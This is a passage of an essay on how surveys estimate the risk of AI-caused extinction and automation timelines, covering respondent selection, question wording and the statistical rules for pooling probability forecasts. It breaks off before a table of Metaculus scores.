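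The organisers would then have direct evidence about people whom ESPAI normally misses, although with a group this small, chance could easily shift the 49% by several points. The 550 people who refused even $300 might also differ from those who accepted. But the worst-case range would narrow from between 9% and 94% to between 23% and 78%. The payments would total $135,000, not much more than the roughly $100,000 it costs to pay 2,000 respondents $50 each.

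ESPAI's 2023 pilot was already a small version of this experiment. Comparing the paid group's answers with those the unpaid group gave before it was also offered payment would show whether money attracted people with different views. There may be too few replies, though, to detect anything but a large difference.

### Panels that the organisers chose

The XPT has no response rate comparable to ESPAI's, because its organisers did not start from a list of everyone in a field. The Forecasting Research Institute approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It then screened people who expressed interest and offered places to those with the most expertise. The tournament began with 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters.

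People who volunteer to debate human extinction for months probably consider the subject more important than most of their colleagues do. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians for AI extinction may therefore be partly due to differences in their social circles, as well as in their knowledge of AI.

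The groups also shrank unevenly. They had been almost equal in size, but by the end 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out, leaving about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. If every superforecaster had put a risk at 0.4% throughout and every expert had put it at 3%, the dropouts alone would have lowered the mean for all participants from 1.6% to 1.3%.

The published medians for each group avoid part of this problem. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is based on 88 people, more than were still taking part at the end, so it must include forecasts from some who had left. But those people could not revise their forecasts in response to the later debates.

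The follow-up survey shows how much a few absences can change the median in groups this small. Ten fewer superforecasters and six fewer AI experts answered it than answered the tournament's extinction question. Those who did answer it had tournament medians of 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for everyone who answered the extinction question. If these figures come from the same stage of the tournament, the absences lowered the medians by a third or more, so most of the missing people must have been among the more worried.

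The 59 safety leaders who gave a median of 25% in February 2026 were an even more narrowly selected group. They were attending a summit on existential security, and the figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. Few people make a career of reducing a risk they consider negligible, and the summit's organisers chose whom to invite from among people who had made this their career. One critic guessed that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

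The safety leaders may still be right. Some people work on AI safety because they were already worried, and others became worried after studying the arguments. Both would raise the group's median estimate, but only the second would give outsiders a reason to put extra weight on the leaders' judgment. A one-time survey cannot separate the two. Researchers could instead ask people new to AI research for their estimates before they choose a speciality, then follow them for several years. This could show whether estimates rise as people learn more or whether people with high estimates are more likely to go into safety.

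### The researcher survey of November 2026

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Sandle presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That conclusion depends heavily on who received the survey and who replied. A majority among randomly chosen conference authors would support it, but a majority among people recruited through safety organisations might consist of those same campaigners. If, for example, 15% of those invited replied and 55% of them favoured slowing or stopping, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%.

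In 2023, about 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. The rise from 35% to more than half in three years does not by itself show a change of opinion, because ESPAI's question had no option to stop and asked which speed would make people feel optimistic rather than which they favour. A change that big is still plausible, given how fast AI has advanced.

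Support for slowing down is also a poor guide to how likely someone thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may support a slowdown because they think 1% is far too high for a technology that could wait a few years. Another researcher may put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

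## What does an average across different questions estimate?

Averaging can make estimates more reliable when they are all estimates of the same quantity. When many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The published figures for AI risk are mostly estimates of different quantities, so averaging them doesn't cancel errors in the same way.

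### Two people who agree

Suppose two people have identical beliefs. Both give a 1% chance to event A, that AI will kill all humans by 2100, and a 10% chance to event B, that AI will kill or permanently disempower all humans by then. In a survey, one person is asked only about A and the other only about B. The average of their answers is 5.5%, which is not the probability either person gives to either event. The tenfold difference between their answers can also look like a sharp disagreement, even though they have the same beliefs.

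If 100 people with these beliefs take part, the result depends on how many of them get each question:

| Asked about A | Asked about B | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.1% | 10% |

If the organisers switched from the top row to the bottom row between two rounds of the survey, the mean would rise almost fivefold without anyone changing their mind.

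The 5.5% is the probability of winning a bet where a coin toss decides whether you bet on A or B. No government or company has to make a decision about such a bet.

An average across questions can hide disagreement too. Suppose one person gives A 5% and B 20%, while another gives A 1% and B 5%. If the survey asks the more worried person about A and the less worried one about B, both answer 5%, so they appear to agree.

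*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines a pooling rule as a function that takes each person's probabilities for one shared set of events and returns the group's probabilities for those same events. It discusses two conditions that might be required of such a rule. If everyone holds the same opinions, the group should hold them too, and the group's probability for an event should depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible states of the world, the only rules that meet both conditions are weighted averages that use the same weights for every event. This theorem is one of the main arguments for averaging, but it only supports averaging answers about the same event. The 5.5% breaks both conditions, because it differs from the probability of extinction that everyone holds and depends partly on their opinions about disempowerment.

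In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) points out that existing rules for combining opinions rarely cover people who have judged different things, although this is the usual situation unless everyone has answered the same list of questions. In one of his examples, exactly one of three outcomes must happen. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives the first two 20% and 60% and leaves the third blank. Averaging the available answers gives 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115%. But the second forecaster's other answers imply 20% for the third outcome. Filling in that number lowers the third average to 35% and the total to 100%.

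### The Harvard audience

A survey from March 2026 shows how hard it is to compare real figures. About 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the discussion, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They analyse the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. One question came from ESPAI, with some changes:

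| | ESPAI 2023, general version | Harvard, before the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 AI researchers | 89 members of the audience |
| Added condition | None | AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" |
| Form of the answer | Any percentage | One of seven ranges |
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Median | 5% | In the 40–60% range |
| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5%, using the midpoints of the ranges |

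The average of the two means is about 33% if each survey counts equally and about 18% if each respondent counts equally. Neither average describes the views of researchers or of the audience, and it is unclear whether either is conditional on AI companies proceeding unimpeded.

Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to the self-selected audience, the different populations, the added condition, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress. They do not estimate how much each contributed, and two figures could not tell them. If the effects simply add up, then

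audience + condition + ranges + date = 34.3 percentage points

This is one equation with four unknowns. The audience might account for 25 points, the condition for 5, the ranges for 1.3 and the date for 3, but 5, 12, 2.3 and 15 points would fit just as well. Some effects could also be negative, or one could strengthen another.

The answer ranges can explain part of the gap. ESPAI's median of 5% falls at the bottom of the Harvard range from 5% to 20%, which has a midpoint of 12.5%. Sorting the researchers' answers into the Harvard ranges would therefore raise their median from 5% to 12.5% without any change in the answers, but most of the gap would still be unexplained.

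The audience probably explains much more. Another question in the Harvard survey used the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The statement was the same each time, so the differences must come mostly from who answered and when. Timing alone is a poor explanation, because the undergraduates answered after the voters and agreed less often. A difference in agreement can't be converted into percentage points of extinction risk, however.

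The study's cleanest comparison is between the same people's answers before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. The median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one. The wording, ranges and people were the same both times, so the talk and discussion probably caused the rise, though some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A list of published estimates could therefore put this audience at 50% or at 70%, depending on whether it used the answers from before or after the event.

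### When averaging over wordings makes sense

The case for combining answers is stronger when two wordings describe the same event. Suppose one wording makes answers 6 points too high and the other makes them 4 points too low. The average of the two is only 1 point too high. If both wordings push answers up, by 6 and 4 points, the average is 5 points too high. The average is therefore never further off than the worse wording, although it may be further off than the better one. This makes averaging a sensible precaution when nobody knows which wording is better, which is why Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts of respondents who named years with those of respondents who named probabilities.

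Adamczewski merges ESPAI's forecasts for the automation of all tasks, which reaches 50% in 2047, and of all occupations, which reaches 50% in 2116. He fits a curve to each respondent's forecast, pools the curves from both questions and takes the median. More than twice as many people answered about tasks, so he resamples the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

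Adamczewski's main reason for merging the task and occupation forecasts is that a consistent person should give the same forecast for both questions. He also argues that readers will remember only one number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two dates lets people choose the one they like, which has mostly been the earlier one. Finally, he argues that anyone who objects to this merger should also object to merging answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, but Grace and colleagues routinely merge those. He has only "moderate" confidence that merging tasks with occupations is an improvement.

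The argument about consistency is the weakest of the three. Respondents who name years and respondents who name probabilities describe the same kind of curve, but the questions about tasks and occupations differed in more than their form. Grace and colleagues also call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. 2073 is a reasonable compromise between two distorted answers if the wording only made some respondents more cautious about the same event, but if they were forecasting two different events, it doesn't estimate the date of either.

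Another argument for merging the answers is that automating every task should also automate every occupation. Two dates 69 years apart therefore cannot both be good summaries of consistent beliefs, and treating them as forecasts of two separate events doesn't remove the inconsistency.

Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 on its own and prefers to say that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Neither of the original dates falls within that period. Adamczewski also wants the separate results to remain available, because a reader who saw only the merged forecast would not learn how much the answers to the two questions differed.

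A simple test for merging two questions is whether a consistent person would have to give both the same answer. The questions about tasks and occupations nearly pass. ESPAI's general and control versions fail because AI could also cause extinction while people remain in control of it. The Harvard and ESPAI questions also fail because someone may think that governments will restrain AI companies and that this will make extinction less likely.

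### Does 5% within a century mean at least 5% overall?

AI Impacts combines answers without averaging them. Its *FAQ* argues that if the median researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, the median for all time is presumably at least 5%. A footnote extends this to the control version. If some respondents give at least 5% to disaster by one particular route, and others give at least 5% to disaster within a century, the group as a whole must give at least 5% to disaster by any route at any time.

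The reasoning is valid for consistent respondents. Anyone who gives a probability of 5% or more for the next 100 years must give at least that probability for all time. If half of a group would give 5% or more for the next 100 years, at least half would also do so for all time, so the median for all time cannot be below 5%. Because ESPAI assigned its question versions at random, the reasoning also applies across groups that saw different versions, apart from chance differences.

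The control version tests whether respondents are consistent enough for this. Its median was 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the general version should have been at least 10%. It was 5%, which suggests that the respondents as a group were inconsistent or that many misread the control version as a conditional question.

The claim of "at least 5%" still holds, because the 1,321 people who answered the general version gave a median of 5%. That direct measurement supports the claim better than the inference does. The slightly lower mean of the 100-year version also fits the inference, but answers from respondents who ignored the deadline would have fit it too.

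The inference is riskier without a direct measurement to check it. If ESPAI had asked only the control version, the same reasoning would have led AI Impacts to report that the median researcher put the overall risk at 10% or more.

Researchers could use ESPAI's existing answers to learn more about what went wrong. They could take all respondents who gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome in the long-run impact question and compare their answers to the three versions of the extinction question. If the version about human inability to control AI raised most people's answers a little, naming a cause would be the likelier explanation. If it raised a few people's answers by 20 or 30 points and left the rest unchanged, misreading would be more plausible.

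### Bounds from what contains what

Probabilities for related events limit one another, and these limits can be useful even when an average would be meaningless. The superforecasters in the XPT gave 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median for AI killing more than half of humanity within five years should lie between these figures, because that event falls between the other two in severity.

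Limits also exist for events that can overlap. If someone gives mass death a 2% chance and a lasting loss of control a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 7%. It is 5% if mass death would happen only with a loss of control, and 7% if the two would never happen together. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows how to find all such limits for any list of events.

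One event's probability can set a bound on another's only if both probabilities come from the same people, or from random samples of the same population, and both events have the same deadline and condition. The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore not a lower limit for what the Harvard audience believes. The definitions must also be precise enough to show that one event contains the other. Adding the probabilities of disasters that cannot happen together requires means rather than medians. Suppose three people give one such disaster probabilities of 0%, 0% and 10%, and give another 0%, 10% and 0%, in the same order. Both medians are 0%, but the median for either disaster happening is 10%, because two of the three people give that a 10% chance.

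Sometimes the answers break the limits, as they did in ESPAI. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues use a method that looks for the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from all the answers. For the two people who agreed about A and B, it returns 1% and 10%, because those answers are already consistent. It matches plain averaging only when everyone has judged the same events and each person's answers are consistent.

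Applied to ESPAI's means, the method would give 17.3% for both the general and the control version, instead of 16.2% and 19.4%, and leave the 100-year version at 14.4%. According to a theorem Hess and Levine describe, the corrected set scores better than the inconsistent one whatever happens, provided the measure of closeness matches the rule for scoring forecasts. But the theorem guarantees a better score only for the set as a whole, not for each number. If respondents misread the control version, 16.2% was the better summary of the general risk, and the correction would make it worse.

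Predd and colleagues tested their version of the method on forecasts about shares, economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each participant judged 34 events, many of them combinations of simpler ones. The method was more accurate than plain averaging in all five sets of forecasts, though only slightly in two. Those outcomes were known within months, and the errors may have been more random than those that arise when many people misread a question in the same way.

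Pettigrew objects that the method can change its result when someone adds an answer that their other answers already imply. His alternative is to fill in each person's missing probabilities in the least opinionated way possible, then pool the completed sets. This works badly for A and B. For the person who gave only a 1% chance of extinction, it splits the remaining 99% equally between disempowerment without extinction and neither disaster. That person now appears to give B 50.5%, which is the 1% for extinction plus 49.5% for disempowerment without it. The other person's 10% for B becomes 5% for each of those two outcomes. The pooled result is 3% for A and about 30% for B, both about three times what the two people believe. Pettigrew would let each person's evidence limit how the gaps are filled. That could prevent this error, but someone would have to specify the evidence.

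### Models that link the questions

A linking model replaces such guesses with stated assumptions. For example, if s is the share of "extinction or disempowerment" that a person assigns to extinction, then

P(extinction) = s × P(extinction or disempowerment)

If extinction made up the same share, s, of every respondent's answer, ESPAI's mean of 16.2% would imply a 1.6% chance of extinction with s at 10% and a 9.7% chance with s at 60%. A future round could measure s by asking a random group of respondents to divide their answer between extinction and the question's other outcome.

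The researchers would need to know what share of their answer each respondent assigns to extinction, because the average share could mislead them. Suppose half the respondents answer 2% and assign a tenth of it to extinction, while the other half answer 30% and assign nine tenths. The mean probability of extinction is then 13.6%, but multiplying the average answer of 16% by the average share of 50% gives only 8%.

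The Harvard question needs a different link. A member of the audience might give extinction or disempowerment a 50% chance if AI companies proceed unimpeded and 10% if they do not. If that person thinks there is a 60% chance that the companies will proceed unimpeded, their answer without the condition is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 34%

Kestin and Soares could have made this calculation for the whole audience by also asking how likely companies are to proceed unimpeded and how high the risk is if they do not. Each link adds assumptions, as converting deadlines does, so the result should be a range that shows how much those assumptions affect it.

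### Separating wording from respondents

A statistical model could estimate several effects at once. One version would be

log-odds of an answer = baseline + wording + group + answer format + year + individual variation

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). "Wording" would be how far a particular phrasing moves the answer, and "group" would be how far a population, such as researchers or Harvard audiences, differs from the others.

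Software can fit this equation to any collection of surveys, but it can estimate the separate effects only if the surveys overlap enough, for example by putting the same wording to different audiences. So far, only the Harvard audience has answered the Harvard wording, so raising the estimated effect of the wording and lowering that of the audience by the same amount would fit the data equally well. Kauk analyzed answers from 241 language models by developer's region, release date and price, and found that more expensive models gave higher estimates. But his data can't be used to estimate the effect of wording, because every model was given the same one.

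In the next ESPAI, a random half of the researchers could get the general version and the other half the same question with the Harvard condition added. If their means were 20% and 26%, the condition would account for six points among researchers. A third group of researchers, choosing from the seven Harvard ranges, would help separate the effect of the ranges from that of the audience. The date cannot be randomised, but asking the general version again would show how much researchers' answers had changed since 2023. This design relies on the condition and the ranges affecting a Harvard audience as they affect researchers. Kestin and Soares would have to assign several versions at random at a future event to check that.

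Other models use the results to determine which surveys to combine. *Combining Data from Surveys and Related Sources* (2022) describes "uncertain pooling", in which surveys can fall into one or more groups and the model pulls each survey's estimate only towards its own group's average. This is useful when several surveys try to measure the same quantity and some may be faulty. For extinction risk, similar numbers are a poor reason to combine surveys, because the questions can differ. The college graduates recruited by the XPT's organisers gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and ESPAI's researchers gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment by AI at any time. A model given only these figures would tend to put the two surveys in the same group.

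## How should answers to one question be combined?

Suppose five people are asked how likely AI is to kill all humans by 2100, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their answers are comparable because the outcome, deadline, wording and answer format are the same. Even so, common ways of combining them give results from 0.7% to 13.2%.

### The rules and what they give

Statisticians call the ordinary mean of n people's probabilities the linear pool:

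P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The five answers add up to 66.1%, so the mean is 13.2%. Ten of those 13.2 percentage points come from the person who said 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. If the number of answers is even, the median is halfway between the two middle answers.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, multiplies everyone's odds, o, and takes the nth root. The result converts back into a probability:

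O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), P = O / (1 + O)

The five people's odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 28, which is a probability of 3.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as taking an ordinary average of the log-odds.

Extremising pushes a combined probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power d greater than one. When d is 1.5, odds of 1 to 28 become about 1 to 147, and the probability falls from 3.5% to 0.7%.

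Performance weighting gives more influence to people who did well on test questions with known answers. In its linear form it is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to one. Suppose the three best performers get weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. If they are the people who said 1%, 5% and 10%, in that order, the result is 4%. If they are the people who said 50%, 10% and 5%, it is 29%. The choice of whom to trust can therefore matter even more than the choice between the mean and the logarithmic pool.

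### One answer of zero

A sixth person now joins the group and thinks extinction is practically impossible. The result depends on how that person writes it down:

| Rule | Five answers | With a sixth answer of 0% | With a sixth answer of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| The same, extremised with d = 1.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.05% |

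A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, whatever the other answers are, unless someone answers 100%. The mean is then undefined, because calculating it would require multiplying zero by infinity. This is a serious problem for surveys in which people round small probabilities down to zero. The middle 90% of answers to ESPAI's general extinction question ran from 0% to 70%, so some researchers presumably answered 0%. The geometric mean of the odds from all 1,321 answers would then be zero or undefined.

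The logarithmic pool is also sensitive to answers that are low but not zero. If the person who said 0.1% had said one in a million, the mean of the five answers would stay at 13.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%.

Whether this sensitivity is good depends on why people give extreme answers. If the lowest answer comes from someone with strong evidence that the others lack, a rule that ignores the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million discards that information. But the median answer from college graduates in the XPT's public survey fell from 2% to one in 30 million after a change in the form. A geometric mean would carry nearly all of that drop into the combined estimate.

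*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that defends the linear pool, makes a similar objection. In a large group, one unreliable person can hardly move the mean of the probabilities, but can move the average of the log-odds as far as they like. The post also describes a case in which the mean is exactly right. Suppose one of the five people has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and you have no idea who that person is. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one to use, so your own probability should be the mean, 13.2%.

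A reader of the post replied by simulating a different case, in which all the forecasters follow the same stream of news but each stops reading at a random moment. Those who read longest tend to have the most extreme probabilities, because they are closest to knowing the outcome. Averaging log-odds gives them more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities for a wide range of settings.

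### Two consistency tests

A group should get the same result whether it combines its answers before or after learning new evidence. Suppose two people put the probability of extinction at 10% and 50%, then learn something that is five times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by five, so the 10% becomes 35.7% and the 50% becomes 83.3%, with a mean of 59.5%. Averaging the original answers first gives 30%, which the same evidence raises to 68.2%.

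The logarithmic pool gives 62.5% by both routes, because multiplying everyone's odds by five also multiplies their geometric mean by five. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only such rule. Dietrich and List warn that without this property, anyone who controls when information comes out can influence the group's opinion. For example, an AI company could choose whether to publish a worrying test result just before or just after a survey.

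Extremising breaks this consistency. If the extremising factor d is 1.5, evidence that arrives before pooling shifts the pooled log-odds 1.5 times as far as the same evidence arriving afterwards. The median preserves the consistency for a yes-or-no question with an odd number of answers, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and the same person stays in the middle.

The other test concerns outcomes that someone merges or splits. Suppose two people estimate extinction and disempowerment without extinction:

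| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Person 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21.4% | 21.4% | 50% |

Suppose one person gives two mutually exclusive disasters probabilities of 40% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 40%. Both people therefore give a 50% chance that one of the disasters happens. The arithmetic means, 25% each, add up to that 50%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 21.4% each, or 42.8% in total. The usual repair is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities of all three possibilities, including neither disaster, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives 22.2% to each disaster and 44.4% to either, which is consistent but still below the 50% that both people gave.

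The combined probability therefore depends on whether the survey's questions cover the parts separately. If a future ESPAI split "extinction or disempowerment" into two questions and pooled the answers to each logarithmically, the total could change even if every researcher's beliefs stayed the same.

According to a theorem that Dietrich and List discuss, only weighted averages preserve unanimous opinions and pass the merging test. But they fail the updating test unless one person has all the weight. So any rule that preserves unanimous opinions and passes both tests must use one person's opinions alone.

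*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this conflict and reports a reply made by the statistician Dennis Lindley and by Genest and Zidek in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argued that a pooled opinion is nobody's actual belief, so it need not follow the rules that one person's beliefs should. This is reasonable if the figure only summarises a survey, but less so if a government plans to adopt the figure as its own estimate and revise it as evidence comes in.

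Linear pooling also does not preserve independence, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes. This weakness matters for estimates built from several steps, such as Carlsmith's. Suppose an argument for extinction has two independent premises. One person gives each premise 10%, so the conclusion gets 1%, and another gives each premise 50%, so the conclusion gets 25%. The mean of their conclusions is 13%, but averaging each premise first gives 30% for both, and multiplying those averages gives 9%.

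### When should the result be more extreme than the answers?

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then finds separate evidence against it and moves to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that each forecaster has evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would have 9 to 1 against it and should give it a 10% chance. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all give 25%.

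Extremising corrects for this. With an exponent d of 2, odds of 1 to 3 correctly become 1 to 9. More generally, if n people start from 50% and have entirely separate evidence, the right exponent is n. If they all have the same evidence but interpret it differently, the right exponent is 1, which means no extremising. If their evidence is partly shared, the right exponent is between 1 and n.

For the five answers about extinction, an exponent of 1 gives 3.5% and an exponent of 5 gives about one in 17 million. Hardly anyone would defend the second figure, which follows from assuming that the five people started from 50% and had no information in common.

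Most people who estimate the risk from AI have read many of the same arguments and seen the same models improve. If one book persuades 100 researchers to raise their estimates, the 100 increases reflect only one book's worth of new evidence. The XPT's participants also spent months explaining their reasons to each other. Dietrich and List suggest that after such an exchange, averaging the opinions makes more sense than amplifying them.

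The starting point matters too. Suppose both forecasters began at 1% instead, and separate evidence moved each of them up to 5%. Combining that evidence gives 21.5%, far above either answer. Extremising 5% in the usual way, with d at 1.5, would lower it to 1.2%. The usual formula pushes away from 50%, whereas the correct one pushes away from the probability that people held before they saw their evidence:

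log-odds of result = s + d × (average log-odds − s)

Here s is the log-odds of the starting point. Few people would start from an even chance that humanity will die out this century, and there is no agreed alternative. Extremising extinction estimates could therefore move them in the wrong direction.

Answers do not show how much evidence they are based on. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) imagine one person who has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and another who has seen 3 in 10. Both give the next toss a 30% chance of heads. If each then saw ten more tosses all come up heads, the share of heads would rise to 36% for the first person and 65% for the second. If both people had seen some of the same original tosses, a group that simply added up their evidence would count those tosses twice.

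Babic and colleagues want people to combine their evidence instead of their probabilities. This is hard for AI extinction, because nobody knows how to count arguments the way they count coin tosses. A more general method treats each answer as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls this method difficult to apply and, in full generality, computationally intractable.

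### Mean, median and trimming in ESPAI's dates

ESPAI's automation forecasts are a real example of how much the rule for combining answers can matter. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the curves they had fitted to respondents' forecasts, and Adamczewski compared this with the median.

For every milestone examined, the median gives a lower probability than the mean in early years and a higher one in later years. For early years, most respondents think automation very unlikely, but a minority give it a high probability, which pulls up the mean. For later years, most are nearly certain of it, and the remaining doubters pull down the mean. The mean forecast for automating all occupations reaches 80% only in 2843, because many respondents doubt it will have happened even centuries from now.

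Adamczewski prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. His main reason for preferring it is that an analyst gets the same curve by taking either the median of the probabilities for each year or the median of the years for each probability. Taking the mean of the years would not work. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

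He could not use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were too close to 0 or 1 for a computer to distinguish them from those values, and many respondents had directly answered 0% or 100%. Computers also store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below one, so an extremely high probability may be rounded to exactly 1 while an equally extreme low one stays above 0. This rounding would bias the result toward the high answers.

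One way around this is to limit how extreme an answer can be, by counting everything below 1% as 1%, for example, and everything above 99% as 99%. Statisticians call this winsorising. It is a form of trimming that pulls extreme answers in rather than deleting them. The choice of limits has a large effect on the five answers about extinction:

| Limits | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% and 99.9% | 3.5% |
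| 1% and 99% | 5.4% |
| 10% and 90% | 14.7% |

Adamczewski found the same sensitivity in ESPAI's dates and rejected the method for headline results, but he used it to estimate roughly how much the ordinary mean discounts extreme answers. The ordinary mean of the probabilities was about the same as a geometric mean with limits of 10% and 90%. He considers such limits extreme, particularly since half the respondents had been asked when automation would become 10% and 90% likely.

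### Do more experts make the average better?

An average does not always improve as more experts contribute. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors can be so heavy-tailed that their average never settles on a stable value, because enormous errors, though uncommon, occur often enough to dominate the total.

An earlier paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), illustrates this with random numbers between 0 and 1. Their running average soon stays close to 0.5. If you replace each number by its inverse, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, the average never stabilises because occasional huge values keep pushing it up.

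Cooke then examined 10,189 forecasts that 698 experts on 40 panels had made about quantities whose true values later became known. The average percentage error kept jumping in much the same way. Averaging a panel's best guesses was barely better than choosing one of its experts at random, and larger panels tended to have slightly larger errors. The 2026 paper concludes that analysts should ask each expert for a probability distribution, for example as a low, middle and high value, and combine those instead of single best guesses.

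This warning applies only partly to extinction estimates. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one person among 1,000 can change the mean by at most a tenth of a percentage point. As a survey grows, the mean answer to an extinction question will settle on what the population believes, which may be wrong. Log-odds have no such limit, and some superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction differed by a factor of 100 billion, so the logarithmic pool is more vulnerable to extreme answers. Averages of dates are more vulnerable still, as the 784,000-year average shows. ESPAI avoids the worst of this by combining curves instead of years, much as Cooke recommends.

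Other researchers have found lighter tails. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* analyses more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets. Large errors were more common than a bell curve would predict, but mostly not so common that the average fails to converge as more answers are added. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging the mean and the median, which gives 9.1% for the five answers.

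### Two camps behind one figure

Suppose that ten people all put the risk of extinction at 30%. In another group, five people say 1% and five say 59%. The mean and median are both 30% in each group, but nobody in the second group would accept that figure. It also hides the fact that half of them see a small risk while the other half think extinction more likely than not.

Adamczewski plotted the probabilities, taken from ESPAI respondents' curves, that all occupations would be automated by 2080 and by 2100. Many were near zero, many were near one, and relatively few were in between. The forecasts for automating all tasks were less sharply divided. A more sophisticated rule for combining forecasts would not necessarily remove such a division. Bordley, commenting on Cooke's work, shows that combining several heavy-tailed forecasts by Bayes' rule can produce a distribution with more than one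 peak, for which a best guess and a margin of error would be misleading.

The simplest remedy is to report the spread next to the combined figure. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual forecasts around his curve, and he is more confident in this than in his other changes to earlier analyses. In his merged forecast, the median probability of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. He wanted to show a wider range, but the middle 95% of forecasts covered almost the entire graph.

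A confidence interval describes how precisely a survey measured the average opinion, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of researchers' answers. For the mean answer of 16.2% to ESPAI's general extinction question, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 17.4%. With four times as many respondents, it would be half as wide, even if they disagreed just as much.

Another option is to report only a range. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss rules that turn answers of 20% and 40% into the interval from 20% to 40%. They find that one such rule has every property on their list, and that no rule returning a single number does. But the range for the five answers would be 0.1% to 50%, and another extreme answer could only widen it. For a large survey, a histogram or the middle half of the answers is more informative.

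### Which rule has scored best?

Since no rule has every desirable property, many forecasters choose one by its track record. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the logarithmic pool typically does better than the linear pool on real data, perhaps because it gives low probabilities more influence.

Results from Metaculus point the same way. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, the scores were:

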